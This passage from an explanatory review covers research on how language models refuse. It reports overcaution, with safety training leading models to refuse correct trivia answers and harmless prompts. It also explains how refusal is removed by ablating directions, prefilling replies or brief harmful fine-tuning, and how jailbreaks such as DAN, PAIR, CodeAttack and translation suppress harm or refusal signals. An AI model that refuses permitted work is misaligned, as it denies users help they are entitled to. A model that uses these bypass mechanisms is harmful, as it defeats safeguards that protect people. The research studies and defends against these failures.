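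Adding different directions did change the reasons Gemma gave for refusing the same harmful requests. With the humanizing direction, all its refusals cited its own nature or limits, such as being an AI without a body. With the incomplete direction, 76% of refusals treated the request as unclear. The effect was weaker in Llama-3 8B, where the humanizing direction most often produced an ordinary safety refusal.

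To explain the common effect, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. They found a core of features shared by all 11 categories, plus others tied to particular topics or styles of refusal. Adding any of the directions would strengthen the shared core.

If there is such a core, removing a safety direction should also weaken refusals that have nothing to do with safety, and in Gemma it did. The researchers tested the model on prompts it had originally refused, 47 per category. After the removal, it refused none of the hate speech or crime requests and only 45% of the humanizing and unsupported ones, which it had refused because of its own limits.

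The size of this side effect varies widely. In a second test, on prompts not used to find the directions, removing a safety direction ended 96% of Gemma's safety and content refusals but only 25% of its refusals of the humanizing, unsupported, incomplete and indeterminate requests. In Qwen 7B, the figures were 92% and 76%. A model without its safety direction may therefore agree to transcribe a recording it cannot hear. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the model has lost track of its limits or just stopped mentioning them.

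Removing a safety direction does not take away a model's ability to refuse. Wang and colleagues told their models to refuse every request and then asked harmless questions. Removing the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Removing directions taken from the instructed refusals themselves, even five at a time, failed to stop refusals in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. But they removed directions only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have restored the signal.

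### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model that declines to answer because it doesn't know is monitoring itself if it uses information about its own knowledge to decide. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of refusal has in common with refusing for safety.

The researchers wrote prompts in matched groups of four. Each group has a knowledge prompt, a safety prompt, and a control for each, with nearly the same wording, that the model should answer. In one group, the knowledge prompt asks for the phone number of a film character, who has none, and the safety prompt asks for the number of a resident in the user's building. The researchers used three chat models and a further-trained version of each. They kept the 213 groups in which all six models refused the knowledge and safety prompts and answered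 both controls.

For each of the two kinds of refusal, Son and colleagues took the average difference between the activations on refused prompts and on controls. The two resulting directions were most alike between a quarter and halfway through the layers, where their cosine was 0.70 to 0.79, a large overlap. They also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, which they take as a sign that the common part dominates. This second figure adds no information because it follows from the cosine $c$ as $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 even for two orthogonal directions.

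The overlap is asymmetric. Probes trained to separate safety refusals from their controls also classified 80–86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58–63% of the safety prompts correctly, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared signal, while knowledge refusals involve an additional component, which stayed near zero until the last few layers. In their account, a model determines whether to refuse before it determines the reason.

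A simpler explanation for the lopsided result is that the knowledge prompts often name something fictional, while their controls name something real. A probe could succeed by learning that difference, which would be useless on the safety prompts. A model could also refuse the knowledge prompts by detecting an invented name, without using any information about what it knows. The overlap is therefore better evidence about two kinds of refusal than about self-monitoring. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found partly shared directions, in a comparison that added ambiguous questions.

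Son and colleagues' training runs provide more direct evidence of interference. As a preparatory step, they fine-tuned each of the three chat models on safety data alone and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or refused before and after this training.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
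|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 63.1 → 48.5 | 19.8 → 19.2 | 17.2 → 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 → 39.5 | 30.3 → 20.6 | 24.5 → 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.2 → 45.5 | 19.6 → 12.6 | 12.2 → 41.9 |

Safety training made all three models refuse many more trivia questions, even though the training data were meant to discourage needless refusals. If the models had been monitoring their knowledge well, the new refusals would have replaced mostly wrong answers. In Llama, they replaced almost entirely right ones. Gemma lost about a third of both its right and its wrong answers, so it seems to have become more likely to refuse without getting better at judging when to. Qwen was more selective, losing 13% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones.

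These results are especially relevant here because they come from safety training itself, not from deleting a direction afterwards. But the training also cut MMLU accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama and 14.5 in Gemma, so some right answers may have disappeared because the models had become worse at the task. Llama refused 75% of a set of harmless prompts when it learned safety refusals before knowledge refusals, compared with 15% when it learned them in the opposite order.

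### How far ablation moves another reading

The earlier formula for removing a direction also gives the immediate effect of ablation on other readings. If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction and $s$ is another direction of length 1, perhaps one that tracks whether the model knows an answer, ablation changes an activation $x$'s reading along $s$ by

$$\Delta = -(s^\top \hat{r})(\hat{r}^\top x)$$

The first factor is the cosine between the two directions, and the second is the strength of the refusal signal on this prompt. Suppose the signal is 10:

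- With a cosine of −0.34, the reading along $s$ rises by 3.4.
- With a cosine of −0.09, it rises by 0.9.
- With a cosine of 0, it stays the same.

If the cosine is negative, the refusal signal was lowering the reading, so removing it raises the reading. With a cosine of 0.75, about what Son and colleagues found between the two kinds of refusal, removing the signal would lower the reading by 7.5.

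Because of the second factor, the same ablation has different effects on different prompts. If a harmless question produces a refusal signal of only 1, a cosine of −0.34 raises the reading by 0.34. Most questions about a model's own state are harmless, so ablation may disturb the answers less than the cosine suggests. But harmless prompts can also have a sizeable component along $\hat{r}$, positive or negative, because difference-in-means fixes the gap between harmful and harmless prompts but not where either group lies relative to zero.

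The effect of a 3.4 shift depends on how far apart the readings for known and unknown answers were before it. The shift is trivial if they differed by 50 units along $s$, but if they differed by 2, it could move every unknown answer past the threshold for "known". An equal shift on all prompts would preserve the gap and act like a change of criterion. A shift that varies from prompt to prompt could also make the two groups overlap more, which would reduce sensitivity.

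*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) used this projection to remove a safety direction before asking models which things have minds.

### Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

The formula covers only the ablation, not what later layers do with the result. Suppose $\hat{r}$ and $s$ are orthogonal, and a neuron in the next MLP reads the refusal signal, subtracts 4, and writes the result along $s$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On a prompt with a refusal signal of 10, the neuron normally adds 6 to the reading along $s$. Ablation sets the signal to 0, so the neuron adds nothing and the reading ends up 6 lower, even though the cosine between the directions is zero. On a prompt with a refusal signal of 3, the neuron already outputs 0, so ablation changes nothing. A linear layer could also link the two directions, but the effect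 would then be proportional to the signal. With a nonlinear layer, the effect can be absent on one prompt and large on another, so cosine similarity cannot predict it.

Rescaling creates a second link between directions. Transformers usually rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. If an activation has length 20 and a component of 10 along $\hat{r}$, ablation shortens it to about 17.3. Rescaling then makes the remaining components, which are all orthogonal to $\hat{r}$, about 15% larger than they would have been without ablation.

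Wollschläger and colleagues observed such effects in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction to be exactly orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ran the model on 128 harmful instructions and measured how closely the activations aligned with each direction at each layer. Removing either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if removing $\mu$ leaves the cosine between the activation and $\lambda$ unchanged at every layer, and vice versa. Because this is tested by running the model, it detects indirect effects that the angle between the directions doesn't show.

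When the researchers penalised any such change during training, they found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction did. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This suggests that the independent directions belong to partly separate mechanisms, though the researchers trained them all on the same target replies, which may have limited how different they could be. The model can also use these directions in normal operation. Adding an optimised string of text to harmful prompts weakened one of the directions without any change to the model, and 36% of these prompts got past the model's refusals.

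Representational independence would be a much better test of whether removing refusal spares self-monitoring than a cosine near zero. The test would have to compare a refusal direction with a self-monitoring signal on prompts where the model has to assess itself. Even if the two were independent, that would show only that the internal signal is unaffected. Two independent refusal directions don't change each other's readings, yet both influence whether the model refuses. Similarly, removing a refusal direction could leave a self-monitoring signal unchanged and still change what the model reports.

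## Why safety training concentrates on the first output tokens

Directional ablation locates refusal in activation space. Qi and colleagues looked at where refusal occurs in the reply and found it concentrated in the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment.

### Comparing a chat model with its base model

The researchers compared chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families with their base models. They needed harmful answers to test them on, which a safety-trained model rarely writes, so they had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards answer the 330 harmful instructions in a benchmark called HEx-PHI. Both models then read each instruction $x$ together with a growing part of the answer $y$. At every position $k$, the researchers compared the two models' probabilities for the next token $v$:

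$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v|x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v|x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v|x, y_{<k})}$$

Suppose that at the start of a reply the chat model gives "I" a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 10%. With all other tokens grouped together, the KL divergence at that token is $0.95 \ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 \ln(0.05/0.90)$, or about 2.0. If later in the reply the chat model splits its probability 60–40 between two tokens and the base model splits it 55–45, the divergence is only about 0.005.

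In both families, the chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Training methods often penalise a model for drifting from its starting point, which limits its total divergence, and in these models most of that divergence was in the first few tokens.

The models' refusals mostly begin with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of the Gemma chat model's began with "I am unable".

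The divergence measures only output probabilities on harmful answers. A change that appears only in the first tokens can still come from adjustments throughout the model's weights.

### Giving a base model a refusing opening

If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin its replies, a base model should become much safer when its reply already begins with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by starting base models' replies with typical refusal phrases and letting the models continue. The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI instructions that received a harmful reply, as judged by GPT-4.

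| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

With the longest opening, the Gemma base model gave fewer harmful replies than the Gemma chat model did with no opening supplied (2.1%). Base models are trained on a lot of text in which people decline to do things, and in that text "I apologize, but I cannot" is seldom followed by instructions. "I apologize" alone works less well, perhaps because many kinds of text can follow an apology.

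This experiment is stronger evidence than the KL curve because it involves changing the opening and observing the effect. It shows that safety training could work by changing only the opening, and the KL curve suggests that the training of these models mostly worked this way.

### An unlikely reply with a likely continuation

The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

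$$P(h|x) = P(h_1|x) \times P(h_{\text{rest}}|x, h_1)$$

Suppose a base model starts its reply to a harmful request with a compliant token half of the time, and completes the harmful answer in 80% of those cases. The probability of a harmful reply is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, so the probability falls to 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. The model now looks safe because it would give a harmful reply to fewer than one in a thousand such requests.

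Another model might have the same 0.0008 probability of giving a harmful answer, but as 0.02 × 0.04. It starts with a compliant token 20 times as often but nearly always returns to refusing. The two models would get the same score on an ordinary safety test, which lets models write their replies from the beginning. After a compliant first token, however, the first model completes the harmful answer 80% of the time and the second 4%. The general weakness of shallow alignment at inference time is that anything that gets a reply past its usual opening, whether by design or by chance, also bypasses most of the safety training.

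### Why training rewards the shortcut

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. People don't naturally write examples in which an assistant starts giving harmful instructions and then stops to refuse, so the model isn't trained to recover from a harmful start.

Reinforcement learning scores the model on replies it wrote itself. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so there is almost nothing left to penalise. If it opens harmfully once in 1,000 replies, a batch of 512 replies contains no such opening about 60% of the time. DPO, the preference method described earlier, can similarly reduce its loss by changing only the first token's probability. The loss depends on the probability of the whole dispreferred reply, which falls by a factor of 500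 if the first token becomes 500 times less likely.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives the reinforcement learning argument a mathematical form. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$ contributes to the harm-reducing part of training only through

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t|y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

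Here $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ is the change in the model's parameters $\theta$ that would make token $y_t$ more likely. If every choice of $y_t$ leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and training does not favor one token over another.

Suppose a model opens with "I" or "Sure" equally often, and the finished reply is harmful 2% of the time after "I" and 98% of the time after "Sure". Before the first token, the expected harm is 0.5. The first token moves it up or down by 0.48, which accounts for $0.48^2 = 0.23$ of the total variance of 0.25, or about 92%. The later tokens together account for the remaining 8%. Young shows that the training pressure on a position shrinks with its share of the variance, and is zero if the earlier tokens fully determine whether the reply is harmful.

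The theorem shows that safety training acts at positions where it is still undecided whether the output will be harmful. These are the first tokens only if harm is determined early. Young's further result, that later positions stay close to the base model, also assumes that each position has its own parameters. In a transformer, all positions share the same weights, so training aimed at the first token can also change the model's behavior at later ones.

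Supervised fine-tuning needs a separate explanation because it trains the model to imitate every token of the example, whether or not the token affects harm. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that a base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun, so it has little to learn from the later tokens. Fine-tuning pushes up the score of a target token in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to it. A token at 1% therefore gets a push 99 times as large as a token at 99%.

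To check the premise, the researchers measured $p$ on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, $p$ rose sharply after the first few tokens of both kinds of reply, then levelled off at around 0.5, whereas their proof assumes values close to 1. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so training on later tokens should still change the model, although pushes towards different wordings of the same refusal may partly cancel out. The researchers acknowledge that the measurements support a weaker version of the theorem.

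*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety training concentrates on early tokens because later tokens receive weaker training signals. The paper attributes this to later tokens depending on longer chains of context and to early tokens influencing everything after them. This explanation would apply to any training on text, so it doesn't easily account for how much else models learn about the later parts of documents. Qi and colleagues could also increase the divergence at later tokens with ordinary fine-tuning on different examples, a remedy discussed later. The content of the training data therefore seems to matter more than token position.

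### Six steps of fine-tuning

A change confined to the first output tokens should be easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful replies on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (weight updates), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The first few tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the fine-tuned model differed most from the original chat model at these tokens. The rapid loss of refusals suggests that safety training had left the model able to write harmful answers and had mainly prevented it from using that ability. Speed alone is weak evidence, since a few steps of fine-tuning can change many behaviors. The pattern across tokens is more informative, as is the finding that restricting how much fine-tuning could change the first five tokens preserved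 most of the refusals.

### Is the pattern special to safety?

A KL curve between a base model and its chat version reflects all of post-training, not just safety training. Outside safety research, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also found that an instruction-tuned model and its base model predict different next tokens less often as the text grows longer. A longer context constrains both models more.

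Bach and colleagues also saw a decline on harmless requests. They counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. Between early and later positions, the count fell from about 45 to 35 for harmful requests and from about 30 to 25 for harmless ones. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so much of the difference between the models may be stylistic.

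*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school math problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on one first token, while the base model spreads its probability more widely. Yet making the chat model start with a different token barely affects how often it gets the answer right. Concentrated probability on the first token therefore does not prove that the token determines the outcome. For refusal, the evidence that the opening does comes from changing it and finding that the rest of the reply changes accordingly.

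Divergence between two models can peak early even when they don't differ in training. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with an identical copy that had a safety instruction in its prompt. Over 500 harmful examples, the divergence between them spiked within the first 10 tokens of the reply and faded after about the thirtieth. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". Because the two copies had the same weights, the peak reflects the point in a reply that determines whether the model helps or refuses.

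The early peak is a reason for caution when testing self-monitoring. Many tests ask a question with a short answer, such as whether the model detects an injected thought, so the first few tokens may contain the entire report. Post-training changes output most at these positions. Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers, not on answers about the model itself, so their results don't show how much training altered such reports. A small divergence at the fiftieth token of a harmful answer also doesn't show that training had little effect on a one-word answer about the model's own state.

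### Newer chat models

Newer chat models also show the early peak, but the divergence doesn't always fall to nearly zero afterward. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bach and colleagues measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones.

Stock openings also persist, but to different degrees in different models. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) checked which token from "I'm sorry" and "I am sorry" had the highest probability in each model when it was given harmful requests. The same token ranked highest for 98.59% of requests in Qwen3-8B, but for only 61.34% in the older Qwen2-7B. These figures measure how consistent the preferred refusal token is, not how often replies begin with it, so they aren't directly comparable with the 96.1% for Llama-2.

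### Reasoning models

A reasoning model starts writing twice, first for its chain of thought and then for its answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested where the outcome becomes fixed. They chose 32 prompts per model on which different chains of thought led to different outcomes, cut the chains off after each sentence, and generated ten continuations from each cut.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. This may be because the DeepSeek model learned to reason by imitating text from a larger model, while GPT-OSS-20B had reinforcement learning and explicit safety training. But the models also differ in size, and the researchers selected prompts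 on which the chain of thought mattered most.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an even earlier change in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. While reading a harmful prompt, each model had a refusal signal similar to that of a matching chat model, but the signal fell at the first generated token. When the researchers made the reply start with a single safety-related token, the share of harmful answers dropped from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model. Starting the reply with an eight-token phrase about safety did no better.

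The first token alone cannot determine whether these models refuse, though, because the vast majority of their replies began with words like "Okay" or "Alright" even when they ended in a refusal. Part of the fall in the signal may also come from how it was measured. Yang and colleagues took their refusal directions from the chat models, and a reasoning model may represent refusal differently once it starts to write.

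*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a different timing for two of the same models. Their probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the chain of thought and fell at its last few tokens, just before the answer. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no fall. But the researchers trained the probe on harmful requests that were refused and ordinary requests that were answered, so it may have learned to detect harmful topics instead of an intention to refuse. If so, a signal for harm could stay high after a signal for refusal had dropped, and the two sets of results would be compatible.

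Training a model to give safe answers may not make its reasoning any safer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compared ways of training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a common algorithm, and a single reward for a safe response, the share of safe answers on a benchmark rose from 72% to 99%, but the score for safe reasoning rose only from 25% to 27%. A method that also rewarded the reasoning reached 99% for answers and 78% for reasoning. The algorithm mattered too, since PPO reached 46% on reasoning with the single reward.

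In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately moved the decision by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. Training had most of its effect on this brief deliberation. Even before training, inserting the decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time. Young's theorem would lead us to expect this, because the outcome is still open during the deliberation. In reasoning models, then, safety training concentrates on the point of decision, which may come at the first sentence, during the reasoning or at the start of the answer, rather than always on the first few tokens.

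### Token depth and the number of directions

Refusal that is shallow in tokens need not be one-dimensional in activation space, or vice versa. For example, a model might compute a single refusal signal at every token and be able to break off a harmful answer after 200 words, which would make its refusal one-dimensional but deep. If a model instead had ten signals for ten kinds of harm, and each affected only the first word, its refusal would be shallow but have ten dimensions.

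Results from real models also show why one measurement can't replace the other. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in ordinary chat models, including Llama 3, a family in which Bach and colleagues found the early peak. The refusal direction may also change during the reply. *HARC* (2026) compared the direction read from the prompt in Qwen-2.5-7B with the one read from reply tokens, and found a cosine of 0.10 at layer 12 and 0.30 at layer 27. A direction found at the end of the prompt therefore may not be the one that operates later.

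Intervening on activations can still produce a shallow change in output. When *Steering Externalities* (2026) added directions for compliance or for a data format to the activations of two chat models, the KL divergence from the unaltered model was highest over the first tokens and then levelled off. A KL curve can therefore peak early even when the change to the activations lasts much longer.

The two properties can still influence each other. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about hazardous knowledge in open form and as multiple choice, where the answer had to be a letter. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions they usually refused in open form. The researchers counted only the first token of the multiple-choice answers, so they would have missed a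 refusal that came after the letter.

The difference was already present in Llama's activations before it wrote anything. For open questions that Llama mostly refused, the activations' cosine with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Disabling the attention heads that promote the answer letter raised the probability of a refusal token from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads did not. Preparing to output a particular first token can apparently weaken the refusal signal itself.

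Shallow safety training may also help explain why removing one direction works so well in chat models. If the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses, an intervention has to change only those tokens, and any other refusal directions that would have acted later have no effect. This would also fit the less reliable results of removal in reasoning models. If this explanation is right, removal works partly because the outcome is settled early in chat models, and its success is weaker evidence than it seems that refusal occupies a single direction throughout the model.

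## Recognising harm and predicting one's own refusals

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. If models usually still represent the harm when they fail to refuse, that supports the idea that refusal is a thin control on top of representations that safety training doesn't change. But harm is a property of the request, so recognising it isn't self-monitoring. Predicting its own refusals is closer to self-monitoring, because the right answer depends on the model as well as the request.

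### Where each signal appears

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read the activations of chat models at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that close the user's turn. A model has processed the full request by either position. But models refused harmful instructions much less often when the researchers left out the template tokens, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

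Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones. To separate harmfulness from refusal, the researchers collected plain instructions that a model had handled the other way, accepting harmful ones and refusing harmless ones. They compared these exceptions with two clusters, one of harmful instructions the model had refused and one of harmless instructions it had accepted. At the last instruction token, the exceptions lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's behaviour.

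Arditi and colleagues took their refusal directions from the template tokens and left open whether those directions represent refusal or harm. The clusters suggest refusal, but *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation. The model may have misjudged the accepted instruction as harmless by the end of the prompt, in which case that position would still encode harm.

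### The reply inversion test

To separate the two explanations, Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction, using difference-in-means at the last instruction token. In their slides, they report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone could not show whether the directions did different things.

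The researchers therefore added a question after each instruction: "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Recognising harm now required the model to agree, while a push towards refusing should make it answer "No". The table gives the typical answers.

| Instruction | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
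| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No (added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No (added) |

The harmfulness results are the stronger evidence. Adding the harmfulness direction normally makes a model refuse, but here it made the model agree, so the direction can't just be a push towards refusing.

The refusal results are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of a harmless instruction unchanged. But "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a word of refusal, so the model would have given it whether or not its judgement had changed. On the bomb request, the refusal direction produced a false answer about harm, either by changing the model's judgement or by overriding it in the output. Neutral answer words such as "A" and "B" might show which. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness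 and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers wrote that without the prescribed words the results can be mixed, and the model sometimes declines to answer.

If the refusal direction overrides the model's judgement, it can turn a truthful yes into a no. It could change answers to any yes-or-no question about the model's own state in the same way.

The separation between the two directions also varies by layer. In Llama-3.1 8B, *HARC* found them closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found no such alignment in a multilingual model, where the cosine between the harm direction and the change that accompanies refusal was at most 0.10 at every layer. That change kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, while the harm signal peaked at layer 9. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also report nearly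 orthogonal directions for judging a request safe and deciding to answer it.

### How much of this information refusal uses

Refusal may draw on only a small part of the information a model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs. As more of the moral information was swapped, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about the level reached with a single harm direction. Llama-3.1 8B seemed to use broader moral information when refusing, so the OLMo-3 result may not generalise.

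The same study followed OLMo-3's moral representations through 25 stages of training. A probe could read moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage, but supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions that carry it by about 40 degrees, and later training left them in their new position. Any computation that relied on the old directions would have had to adjust. Supervised fine-tuning covers much more than safety, so we can't attribute the rotation to refusal training.

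### What jailbreaks suppress

Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but that the harmfulness signal stayed high for some jailbreaks. They used the harmfulness signal to build Latent Guard, a classifier that checks whether a request lies closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasion prompts that had gotten past Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Qwen2 had therefore represented most of these requests as harmful and answered them anyway. In the remaining quarter, the harmfulness signal seems to have failed.

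Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had earlier found evidence for a different conclusion, that jailbreaks often work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests in four chat models. They built a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful questions and harmless rewrites with nearly the same wording, then measured how closely the activations at the end of the prompt aligned with it. Successful jailbreaks lowered this alignment in most of the models, strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B.

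Token position probably explains part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues read their vector at the tag that marks the end of the instruction, a template token where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal, so what looks like a weaker harm signal may be a weaker refusal signal. Ball and colleagues were aware of the problem and built a second vector from the average over all tokens of the instruction. With that vector, the reduction was smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but it didn't disappear. They had also validated the first vector by showing that adding it causes refusals, but both of Zhao and colleagues' directions do that, so the test doesn't show whether the vector represents harm or refusal.

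A jailbreak prompt may also end with a harmless task, and activations at the end of the prompt may then partly reflect that task. The two types that lowered the signal most, "distractors" and "poems", surround the harmful request with unrelated tasks. In the paper's examples, one ends by asking for a biscuit recipe and the other for a haiku about Kant's ethics. These weren't the most successful jailbreaks. In Qwen 14B, a role-play prompt that lowered the signal much less worked on 96.88% of requests.

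The two groups also measured different things. Suppose harmful requests average 10 along a harm direction, harmless ones average 0, and a jailbreak lowers a request from 10 to 6. Ball and colleagues would find a large reduction, but Zhao and colleagues would still find the request closer to the harmful cluster. A weaker harm signal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped judging the request harmful.

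*HARC* suggests that jailbreaks also differ in what they suppress. In Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers measured both signals on three kinds of successful jailbreak:

- DAN, which asks the model to play a persona without rules, lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high.
- PAIR, which rewords the request, lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal.
- CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both.

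The PAIR result is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. Perhaps refusal also requires the harm signal, or the direction measured at that layer isn't the one that determines the reply.

Translating a request can cause either failure. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated harmful requests into 17 other languages. In Llama-3.1 8B, the share that got past refusal rose from about 8% in languages such as English and Spanish to over 70% in languages with less training data. For languages in the middle range, such as Hindi and Turkish, linear probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell close to chance in late layers. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each language, so the information the probes found may not lie along the directions that trigger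 refusal.

### Reading harm in the middle of a reply

A harm signal that is missing at the end of the prompt can return once the model starts to write. *HARC* calculated a second pair of harm and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of replies. It then measured replies to successful jailbreaks along these directions, at the token where the signals peaked for each type of attack. In replies to DAN and PAIR attacks, both signals were strong again, yet the models kept complying. This fits the earlier finding that the opening of a reply largely determines whether a chat model refuses.

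Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found a way to detect harm much later in a reply. Partway through the reply, they inserted a copy of the assistant header, the short run of template tokens that normally separates the user's message from the reply. At the very start of a reply, activations from harmful and benign conversations overlapped. As the reply grew longer, activations at the inserted header separated the two groups more clearly, whereas the groups became harder to separate at the last ordinary token.

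The researchers saw this trend in two-dimensional maps of Llama-3.1 8B's activations. Such maps can distort distances, but linear probes confirmed the difference between the two kinds of token. The researchers trained the probes on 600,000 samples, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of each reply. Across several model families, probes at the header classified more than 99.5% of held-out samples correctly and were consistently more accurate than probes at the last ordinary token.

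They then used the header to restore refusal in two ways. In the first, the model writes up to 20 tokens after an inserted header, and any refusal in them replaces the rest of the reply. In the second, a probe at the header stops the reply when it detects harm. To test both, the researchers began replies with long harmful passages written by a deliberately misaligned model. The table gives the percentage of replies that Gemma 2 9B refused, or that a check stopped, after 500 tokens of such text. It also includes an older method, which prompts the model to judge whether its own reply was harmful.

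| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Ask the model | 99.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.7 |
| Reinsert the header | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Probe at the header | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

Reinserting the header probably works because it returns the model to the start of a reply, where safety training has most of its effect. It also worked in Claude Sonnet 4, which refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but over 95% of the time with the header reinserted, even after 500 tokens.

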